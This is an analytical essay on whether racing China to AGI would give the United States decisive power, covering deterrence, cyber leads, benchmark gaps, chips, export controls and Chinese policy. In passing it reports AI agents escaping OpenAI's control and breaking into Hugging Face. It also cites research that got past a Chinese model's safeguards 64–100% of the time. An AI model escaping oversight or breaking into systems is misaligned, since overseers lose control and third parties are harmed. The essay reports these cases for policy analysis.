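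The attacker has to get all of this right the first time. Suppose a rival has 100 weapons in separate places, and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |

Even a 99.9% chance of destroying each weapon in an arsenal of about 100 leaves a one-in-ten chance that at least one survives, and *A Stable Nuclear Future?* argues that a low probability of a single surviving weapon could be enough to deter an attack. Failures also wouldn't be independent, because one mistake in the tracking software could leave dozens of weapons intact. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent adviser could give its leader a reliable estimate of the odds, because nobody can rehearse the whole attack.

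### Whether cheap engineering changes the answer

Pimpale replies that these tasks have been too expensive rather than physically impossible. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile, the defender would have the advantage. He expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, even without better robots, because much of the cost of aerospace products is engineering and paperwork.

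His figures make the tenfold estimate look optimistic. He finds that research and development accounts for 28–48% of spending at two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, and administration for another 21–22%. The remaining 31–51% is the direct cost of manufacturing and launches. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total spending would fall by only a half to two-thirds. To reach a tenfold saving, AI would also have to make parts and production much cheaper. This is possible for some parts, such as star trackers, which tell a satellite which way it is pointing. A star tracker can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. But in his illustration, the interceptor gets a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold saving would only bring it down to the price of the missile, and decoys cost much less than missiles.

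Still, the argument shows how a lead of many years could become decisive, especially if the leader could also outspend its rival. A lead of a few months wouldn't be enough. The leader would have to launch a huge number of satellites and interceptors in plain view, and a follower six months behind would have the same cheap engineering before the leader finished. In the meantime, the follower could build more weapons, hide some abroad or try to sabotage the leader's AI.

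Supporters of racing can answer that superintelligence might discover something nobody has thought of. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a country that alone had it might be as overwhelming "as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs". Fearon objects that if people may attribute any ability to AI, they can imagine endless threats with no possible defence. He admits that deterrence would fail against an AI that could brainwash the officers in charge of the weapons, but finds this far-fetched. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) replies that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. It cites a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them.

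Rendall and colleagues are right about this, so nobody should put the chance of a decisive discovery at zero. But there is much less evidence for it than for AGI arriving soon. Forecasters of AGI can extend measured trends, but there are no such trends for weapons that haven't been invented. Even if such a weapon did exist, the leading country would also have to be sure it could control an AI capable of inventing it.

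### Power in smaller wars

Amodei's drones could matter a great deal in wars that don't threaten a nuclear power's survival. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and drones have helped Ukraine hold off Russia. Fearon thinks AI could help China find and hit American bases and ships at the start of an attack on Taiwan. American forces in the region are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and it takes time to disperse and better protect them. A lead of even a few months could help if it came at the right moment.

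Fearon guesses that AI will favour the defender once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better targeting makes them easier to hit. That may not help much in the months when only one side has it. The fate of Taiwan matters a great deal, but it is part of an ordinary military competition between the United States and China that has gone on for decades. Protecting Taiwan gives the United States a strong reason to build good drones and defences against them, but a much weaker reason to rush towards superintelligence.

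### Diffusion, factories and "Lead in what?"

Some critics doubt that the country with the best AI would become much more powerful. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from past industrial revolutions that countries rise by spreading a broadly useful technology through their whole economy, and that where it was invented matters much less. In the late 19th century, Germany led the world in chemistry, and Europeans made many of the era's great discoveries. The United States pulled ahead because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers, who put new machines to work across many industries. Ding and Allan Dafoe have applied similar reasoning to electricity and military power. Katzke and Futerman cite their work for the claim that if AI spreads gradually, rivals can probably stay roughly level.

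Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, asks what the leading country would be leading in. The United States might have the AI that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China uses AI in more of its factories, hospitals and phones. Amodei's drones would need minerals, components, electricity, trained units and a way to reach the battlefield. Bauschard also asks whether an advantage would work outside a benchmark, defeat the other side's countermeasures and survive the next model release. He accepts that the United States has to keep up with China. The United States already has an advantage in some of the physical resources he lists, since estimates put its number of data centres at more than ten times China's.

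People who expect AGI soon have a good reply to Ding. New technologies used to spread slowly partly because people had to train engineers to use them. A general AI remote worker could do the engineers' work, and a company could run as many copies as its chips allowed. These copies could redesign factories, write training manuals and find new suppliers. Aschenbrenner goes further and expects robot factories to build more robot factories, with the economy growing by tens of percent a year.

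Even on optimistic assumptions, the leader would need time to pull far ahead economically. If its economy grows by 30% a year while the follower's stands still, a six-month lead raises the ratio of the leader's economy to the follower's by 14%, and a two-year lead raises it by 69%. If the follower then gets the same AI and grows just as fast, the ratio stops rising. Aschenbrenner expects the leader's economy to dwarf the others within at most a decade. At 30% a year, it would be nearly 14 times its original size after ten years, but for it to pull that far ahead, its rivals would have to go the whole decade without comparable AI.

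Some delays also have little to do with a shortage of clever workers. Fearon gives the example of an AI with a brilliant idea for a drone swarm. Somebody has to choose a site for the factory, settle which service pays for the drones, and train units to use them, and the people involved want different things. An AI could advise all of them, but it can't make them agree. He suspects that the biggest military gains will go to whichever country reorganizes its defence industry best. A government could reduce these delays by giving AI more authority, and might do so if it felt threatened enough.

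### A six-month edge in cyberattack

Hacking is a good test of whether a short lead in AGI would give a country decisive power, because it needs no new factories. Thousands of copies of a model could start work within hours of the model finishing training. If a short lead can't be decisive in hacking, it is unlikely to be decisive with weapons that take years to build.

Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents like those that escaped OpenAI's control this summer could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was writing about an accident, but a government with such a swarm could presumably do the same deliberately. Damage of $300 billion would equal about 1% of America's annual output of around $30 trillion. An attack on that scale would be among the worst in the country's history, but it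 wouldn't force a nuclear power to surrender. Amodei does expect the possible damage to grow as AI improves.

An attack timed to the start of a war would be more useful. Fearon thinks a state that could disable its enemy's communications and sensors, while finding every enemy intrusion into its own, could win conventional battles much more easily for a while. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. The attacker would need to get into the right systems before the war, keep its access secret, and hope the enemy didn't change those systems in the meantime. If both sides had similar abilities, neither could be sure its own weapons would work, which might make both more reluctant to start a war.

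How long the lead would last is disputed. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra said that a lead of six to nine months in advanced cyber capabilities "really matters". He thought American companies could be about 18 months ahead if Chinese developers weren't training their models on the output of American ones. Once the trailing country has a similar model, it can search its own software for the same flaws and fix them. An attack also reveals something about how it was done. Stuxnet spread beyond its target, and researchers around the world analyzed its code. Iran replaced the damaged centrifuges and continued enriching uranium.

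Some of the benefits would outlast the lead. The leader could plant hidden access in a rival's networks and use it years later, or read secrets that stay valuable. It could also use its better model to fix flaws in its own software before anyone else could find them. These benefits give an intelligence agency good reason to want the best model early, but they don't amount to control over a rival.

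### The economic value of being first

The company with the best model can charge more for it, but often not for long. In his ChinaTalk interview, Amodei estimated that the cost of producing a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, and said that several companies would soon be making such models cheaply. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train would cost $250 million a year later. The leading company has to keep spending on better models to stay ahead.

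A country gains mostly from using AI, and it can do that without having built the first AGI. Suppose AGI would eventually raise a country's output by 10%, but the country gets it six months late. If every business could adopt it overnight, the delay would cost about 5% of one year's output. For a $30 trillion economy, that is a one-time loss of $1.5 trillion, after which the country catches up. The real loss would probably be smaller because businesses would take years to adopt AGI. It could be larger if the first companies to sell AGI locked in their customers, or if the leader used those six months to build something that followers couldn't copy.

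A shortage of chips could hold a follower back for longer. In another chapter of the Perry World House collection, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage predicts that other states won't be far behind the United States in AI, and that their main limit will be computing power to adapt and run it. Anthropic similarly writes that democracies have a substantial lead in compute, while Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models. If two countries have the same model but one has five times as many chips, that country can run five times as many AI workers for as long as the difference in chips lasts.

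## How far China is behind the United States in AI

The best Chinese models are roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones. The United States has at least five times as much computing power, while China has far more electricity. People who disagree about how far behind China is are often comparing different things, and even estimates of the gap between models depend heavily on who tested them.

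### The gap between the best models

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. These data end in December 2025.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation runs its own tests. When it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, CAISI (2026) treated AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

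p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

CAISI estimates models' abilities and benchmarks' difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It scores ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 90% of the time, DeepSeek V4 would succeed about 39% of the time. DeepSeek V4's closest American match was GPT-5, which was eight months old.

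Later tests have mostly found a somewhat smaller gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a June model from the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the same model's hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers its successor, GLM-5.3. Both models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them.

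| Measured by | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |

Measured in percentages, the gap looks almost closed. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best Chinese model 2.7% behind, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a state-owned newspaper.

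The meaning of such percentages depends on what was measured. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 tied with GPT-5.5 on one set of competition maths problems, trailed by six percentage points on graduate-level science questions, and trailed by 34 points on rewriting software in another programming language. Both models got nearly everything right on the maths, so those problems couldn't have shown a difference. Averaging in many easy tests makes the overall gap small. Stanford's 2025 Index drew its overall comparison from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. If the 2.7% is also a gap in Arena ratings, which are around 1,500 for the best models, it is about 40 points, and people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. That preference is weak evidence of which model is better at a week-long research project.

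Hard new tests show a much larger gap. In late November, Kan and colleagues found that the top six models on GDPx, a set of very difficult professional tasks, were all American. The sixth scored 10.1%, so the best Chinese model scored at most about half of GPT-6.2 Astra's 19.3%. A month earlier, 박 (2026) reported in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was only three points behind the best American model on Artificial Analysis's general index.

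### Why the estimates in months differ

DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models that were two months old, whereas CAISI put it eight months behind. Developers choose which results to publish, and they can train their models for well-known public tests. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and included some that aren't public. It works for a government with a stake in the answer, and its decision to give hacking as much weight as mathematics affects the total. But its methods are more trustworthy than a developer's own reporting.

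Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking at a 40% lower price, but it was well behind the best American models at hacking. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took the ranking and price as a sign that the American lead might have collapsed. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, which involved turning 41 known browser flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. Hacking is only one skill, so these results don't prove that Kimi K3 was far behind in everything, but they do show that the American lead hadn't disappeared.

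The estimated gap also depends on the formula used. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 in July, and American models scored 148 in December and 152 in February. The gap is seven months if the Chinese model is matched to the December model and five if it is matched to the February one. The pseudonymous writer scaling01 recommends fitting a smooth line to each country's models and measuring between the lines, so that the answer depends less on release dates (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*).

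Faster progress by the leading models in 2026 may also have made China seem to catch up more quickly than it did. Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models have been four months, or eight points on its index, behind the best closed ones. But it also found that the leading models had gained only 14 points a year from September 2024, and at that pace eight points would take seven months. Both findings can be true if the leaders have recently been improving at about 24 points a year. That change in pace would cut the gap from seven months to four even if the gap in ability stayed the same.

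All of these estimates compare models that outsiders can test. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking, only to selected partners. If American companies hold their models back for three months and Chinese companies release theirs immediately, the true gap is three months wider than it looks. Some Chinese developers now keep their best models closed as well, so outsiders can't tell how large this correction should be. The correction matters a lot for the racing argument because companies use their internal models to speed up AI research.

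Chinese models can come out ahead when compared on ability per dollar. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer said that for many routine tasks, cheaper models are good enough and can cost up to 50 times less. On the very hard tasks in GDPx, though, OpenAI's models gave the best results for the money at almost every budget. A company may therefore reasonably choose a Chinese model to sort customer emails, but would probably choose an American one to automate AI research.

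A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China concludes that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in areas such as hacking. Its main evidence is that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which had come out five months earlier, but a five-month gap is hardly different from a six-month one. The committees make a stronger case about safeguards, which anyone can strip from a downloaded model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic report getting past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time even without stripping them. When a follower gives its models away, it can give hackers everywhere, and not only its own government, an ability that only the leader had.

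### Chips, electricity, talent and use

The United States has its clearest advantage in computing power. Just Security, a law and policy website, cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the US share of the world's high-end AI computing power at 74% and China's at 14%.

The gap in chip production is wider still. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China's share of installed computing power is much higher, mainly because Chinese companies also own American chips. Writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, Feith estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. Huawei's newest chip still lags behind Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022.

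Chinese developers have been good at working around this shortage. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025 with about 4.2 × 10^24 calculations, about a sixteenth of Epoch's rough estimate for GPT-5. Yet Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on Epoch's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. But efficient training helps less with running millions of AI workers or thousands of research experiments, the uses of compute that matter most after AGI.

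China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so it is less likely to have finished data centres waiting for power. For now this advantage is limited because China has too few chips to use the power. It would matter more if Chinese factories could make large numbers of inefficient chips, since cheap electricity makes them less costly to run.

No single measure captures talent well. According to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford report, the United States produced 50 notable models and China 30, while China produced 41% of the top papers. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, calls their staff "world-class". In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) argues that Washington can't stop Chinese progress by crippling one company, because China has dozens capable of producing a strong model, while the United States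 has three leading companies.

The use of AI in industry is even harder to compare. The Stanford report puts China ahead in robots. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China, describes a Chinese strategy of releasing open models and quickly putting AI to use across the economy. American businesses use many Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. This is a success for Chinese exporters, but it doesn't mean that Chinese factories use AI more than American ones do.

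### What export controls do

The United States and its allies bar companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips and the machines needed to make them. The most important of these machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print very fine patterns on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. China also struggles to mass-produce the fast memory that AI chips need. Controls on older chipmaking machines are weaker, and many apply only to particular Chinese companies.

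Washington has loosened its rules on chip sales to China since 2025. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for China, but it allowed them again within months. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. But according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*, Beijing ordered a block on H200 imports in January 2026 and told companies not to buy the chips unless necessary.

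Chinese companies also get around the controls. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced American chips to China. American officials and news reports say that DeepSeek trained its newest model on banned chips. Anthropic's paper cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in data centres in Southeast Asia. This was legal when the paper came out in May, because the controls covered selling chips but not renting time on them from abroad.

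### Copying American models

Distillation is a cheaper way to catch up. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of distilling American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, responds that distillation is a "widely accepted industry technique" and that American companies are turning it into a national security threat.

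Both descriptions can be true, since a normal technique may still break a supplier's rules. It is harder to tell how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites Kimi K3's weak hacking results as some evidence for this. A model trained on another model's answers would be worst at the tasks the other model refused, and American companies block much hacking. But Moonshot may just have worked less on hacking. Two months later GLM-5.3 did well at building attacks, which would be hard to explain if Chinese developers could only copy answers that American models give freely.

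Distillation also has limits. The follower needs a good model of its own to start with and enough chips to train it, and it can learn only from models it can question. Theft is more dangerous because a spy who stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would have all of its abilities at once, even if the company had never released it.

### Anthropic's two scenarios and the argument over controls

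Anthropic's paper describes two scenarios for 2028, which depend on what the United States does about chips and the copying of its models. In the good scenario, it has stopped most chip smuggling, cut off China's access to foreign data centres and curbed distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so when an American company makes a leap like Mythos Preview, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the bad scenario, the loopholes remain and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts them to use faster, sells cheap AI abroad and has a formidable force of AI-assisted hackers.

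The bad scenario closely resembles the end of 2026. Anthropic judged rather than calculated its estimate for the good scenario, which matches the 18 months that the company's Tarun Chhabra suggested. Some early signs support it. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

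Anthropic argues that a lead in compute compounds, because more chips also allow more of the experiments that lead to better algorithms. It quotes Chinese executives, who have a strong interest in getting American chips but know how a shortage affects them. One called the impact of supplying controlled chips to China "huge, really huge".

The main argument against controls is that they push China to build its own chip industry. Once Huawei has guaranteed customers at home, it can improve with each generation and eventually compete with Nvidia abroad. Controls also cost American companies sales that would pay for research. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the United States is better off if Chinese developers depend on American technology. Eye on China argues that the controls have so far not created a large gap between American and Chinese models.

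Anthropic replies that China began its huge chip programmes years before the controls, and that Huawei is falling further behind. Beijing turned away the American H200 chip to protect its own manufacturers, which supports part of this reply. China will probably keep pursuing self-reliance whatever Washington allows. Still, years of controls may be one reason it no longer wants to depend on American suppliers.

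Much of this dispute depends on when AGI arrives. If export controls push China to build a chip industry that catches up in 2036, that is a serious drawback, but it doesn't help China in a contest that ends in 2029. Someone who expects AGI within three years should therefore find the controls more attractive than someone who expects it in 15.

Both companies have a lot of money at stake. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China. Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese models and, as a large buyer of chips, could benefit if fewer went to Chinese customers. These interests are a reason to trust the production figures and the government tests more than either company's predictions.

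### Running faster in front of someone who copies

If Chinese developers catch up mainly by copying, faster American progress speeds them up too. Suppose they need six months to reproduce whatever American companies release. If the American companies double their pace, their lead in ability grows to 12 months of progress at the old pace. As with automated research, however, the United States still has only six months to use that lead.

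Now suppose that the American companies keep their old pace, but better security and tighter controls make copying take 12 months. The gap in ability is again worth 12 months of progress, but the United States has twice as long to use it and hasn't had to rush the development of more dangerous models. On these assumptions, protecting models and chips is a better way to get ahead than speeding up, and it would leave more time for safety work.

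A supporter of racing can answer that Chinese developers do much of their own research, which doesn't speed up just because American research does. To the extent that this is true, faster American progress does lengthen the lead. Copying also requires chips, so a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute may not keep up when the leader doubles its pace. A company using AI to speed up its research could also keep its best model private, so that rivals couldn't query it to copy it.

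That last plan gives up revenue that pays for chips, and it works only if nobody steals the model or the methods behind it. Anyone racing China therefore needs good security too. The United States can improve security while moving fast, but the two goals conflict when a company has to choose between releasing a model now and spending two months making it harder to steal or distil. Releasing it now brings in two more months of sales, but also lets Chinese competitors start copying it two months sooner.

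## Whether China is trying to build AGI first

China is a few months behind the United States in AI capability, but that doesn't show what its goals are. The Chinese government certainly wants the country to be strong in AI, and several Chinese companies openly want to build AGI. But the argument for racing depends on the Chinese state rushing to reach AGI or superintelligence first so that it can dominate other countries, and there is little evidence so far that it is doing so.

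### What the government plans

In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Xi Jinping has since chaired two Politburo study sessions on AI, according to Yu Xiaohui (2026), the head of a state think tank. Yu wrote in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, that faster AI development is a strategic question for China.

The "AI Plus" plan of 2025 is the Chinese government's fullest account of what it wants AI for. The plan aims to spread AI across industries, most urgently to help the economy and cope with demographic change. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that the plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which are all technologies that countries benefit from by using them widely.

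In its five-year plan of March 2026, the Chinese government promises to "explore pathways" towards developing AGI. Transformer considers this noncommittal and notes that the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI". Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, replies that the plan lists AGI separately from "general-purpose large models", so the term must now mean something more. Qian is probably right about the word, but the promise is one item in a list that also includes robots and swarms of AI agents, and AGI doesn't appear in the plan's executive summary. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", where "AGI-pilled" is slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything.

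Party writers do use competitive language. In July, a *Qiushi* commentary (2026) on a speech by Xi argued that China had to master core technologies to win the initiative, and that stability without speed is stagnation. In another Party journal, Yang Jianlei (2026) complained that China is used to following other countries' inventions and needs to start leading. But Yang also calls AI a tool of production rather than another kind of mind, and wants China to stop copying the Western method of piling up chips and electricity. The scholar Di Dongsheng, in *China's AI Strategy*, hopes that open models will draw developing countries to Chinese AI, much as Mao's forces took the countryside before the cities. Di wants China to win by having everybody use its technology, which doesn't require reaching AGI first.

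### State money for AGI research

Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank, warns against assuming that the Party is indifferent to AGI. The state builds computing centres, pays for research and competitions, and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are supposed to turn the results into breakthroughs at scale. According to CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*, developers in Wuhan expect AGI to emerge from data on all kinds of human activity, with each use of the system helping to improve it. Qian adds that in April 2025 the Politburo heard from Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks of AGI as machines that can act in the physical and social world and adapt to it.

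The state is therefore paying for some AGI research. But a government that expected the first country with AGI to rule the others would probably pool its scarce chips in one or two laboratories, and Transformer finds no concerted effort to do this. Turning away Nvidia's H200 chips would also be a strange choice if Beijing thought the race would be over by 2028, though it makes sense if the goal is self-reliance in ten years. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence."

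### What the companies want

Company leaders talk about AGI much more freely than officials do.

| Speaker | View | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | His laboratory has bet on three routes to AGI: maths and code, natural language, and models that also handle images and sound | Qian |
| Zhang Peng, Zhipu (Z.ai) | AI should act in the world, learn from the results and modify itself | Qian |
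| Yan Junjie, MiniMax | AGI has to handle more than text | Qian |
| Ren Zhengfei, Huawei | China should use AI on practical problems, while Americans pursue AGI to answer philosophical questions | Qian |

Many Chinese researchers also expect a different route to AGI than American companies do. They think AGI will need embodied AI, meaning robots or other machines that learn by acting in the physical world. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, holds this view. Learning through robots takes longer than learning from code, so those who hold this view have less reason to expect AGI within a couple of years. The embodied route also suits a country with many factories and too few chips, and Qian suspects that the chip shortage helped make the theory popular.

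Some companies are nevertheless working towards AI that improves itself. Jacques Thibodeau reports in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Thibodeau's impression is that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. A company that expects AI to match its engineers but not go far beyond them sees a valuable product, but has less reason to think that whoever is first will dominate everyone else, or that people will lose control.

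The clearest exception is Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu. In September 2025 he called AGI a certainty and only the first step toward superintelligence that can improve itself. ChinaTalk (2025) described this as the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted the idea. Alibaba sells computing power, so Wu has a commercial reason to predict high demand for it. *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* describes a "faith gap" in Chinese technology companies, where people talk about AGI constantly without believing in it. Investment is a better test of belief than speeches, and even the companies that believe in AGI have raised relatively modest sums. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion from investors and its sale of shares, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

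### The *Qiushi* article

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* published *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*, an article signed Qing Yuan. It warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan wrote that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet, according to Thibodeau. Others may read the passage as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 to mean a looser "intelligence burst". The translation matters little, because Qing Yuan also describes advanced AI agents as continually evolving, and the words about goals and survival are clear enough.

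More importantly, this is one sentence in a long article about international governance. The warning comes after mentions of forged recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and military AI that could escalate a conflict. Qing Yuan then complains about export controls and exclusive clubs of countries, and suggests starting cooperation with easy subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. The article calls for keeping AI under human control but not for slowing down.

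The warning also wasn't entirely new. In July, after OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote on *Qiushi*'s website that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk. Zhong blamed the incident on America's market-led approach, which makes the risk convenient for a Chinese journal to discuss. Earlier in the year, People's Daily (2026) went further and printed an interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who warned against an arms race and said it would be better to go slightly slower and make AI safe.

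Other official writing has a different emphasis. In September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). His chief worry was that AI could disturb social stability, and his essay didn't mention human extinction (Thorbecke, 2026, *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*). *Qiushi*'s website republished Qing Yuan's passage on 27 November, so the editors evidently stood by it. But four days later, Zhang Hongshi (2026), who heads a provincial academy, wrote about AI safety in *People's Daily* and included loss of control among the risks without mentioning human survival.

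The article is good evidence that a writer can now discuss AI as a threat to humanity in the Party's main theory journal, but weak evidence that China's leaders believe in the threat. It also doesn't show whether they would race. The idea of an intelligence explosion convinces many Americans that a short lead could be decisive, and an official in Beijing who took it seriously might decide either to be careful or to hurry.

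### How the race story spread in Washington

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that the story of a race to decisive power is a "dangerous fiction" that people in or close to the American technology industry did most to create. The history published in Transformer draws on a paper he wrote with three co-authors, one of whom wrote the article. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the organisations mentioned in the article.

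In 2017, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete with it. One official later concluded that the warning "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022.

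The idea of a race to AGI in particular took hold in the Biden administration after ChatGPT came out. Some officials believed that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate for good. According to Transformer, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and research organisations such as RAND, which had money from Open Philanthropy, helped shape this view. Amodei and Aschenbrenner then made versions of the case in widely read essays. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a Manhattan Project-like programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission's 2026 report attributes a quite different strategy to China, based on open models and rapid adoption.

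Companies also used China as an argument against regulation. When California considered requiring safety tests for powerful models in 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright rules. In 2025, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that they said would help China. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy, told Transformer it was an "open secret" in Washington that you can get anything done by attaching the word China to it.

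This history explains why the belief spread so easily, but the belief could be true even though it is useful to lobbyists. The companies also want different policies. Anthropic and Nvidia, for example, disagree over chip exports. Some people who talk about the race are sincere, as Transformer acknowledges, and the alarm in Washington began with a real Chinese plan. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is strongest where it relies on Chinese policy and spending, because the motives of American lobbyists are not evidence of Beijing's intentions.

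### Why the evidence might mislead

Chinese policy could change quickly. The five-year plan released in 2026 mentions AGI, which the 2025 AI Plus plan did not. Dean Ball, an American AI policy expert whom Qian quotes, worries that if China comes to believe in AGI late, it may take dangerous steps to catch up. Beijing could probably order companies to pool their existing chips within months, though building many more would take years. The United States might get little warning. That is a good reason to watch China closely and protect the American lead in chips, but a much weaker reason to accept extra danger now in response to a decision China hasn't made.

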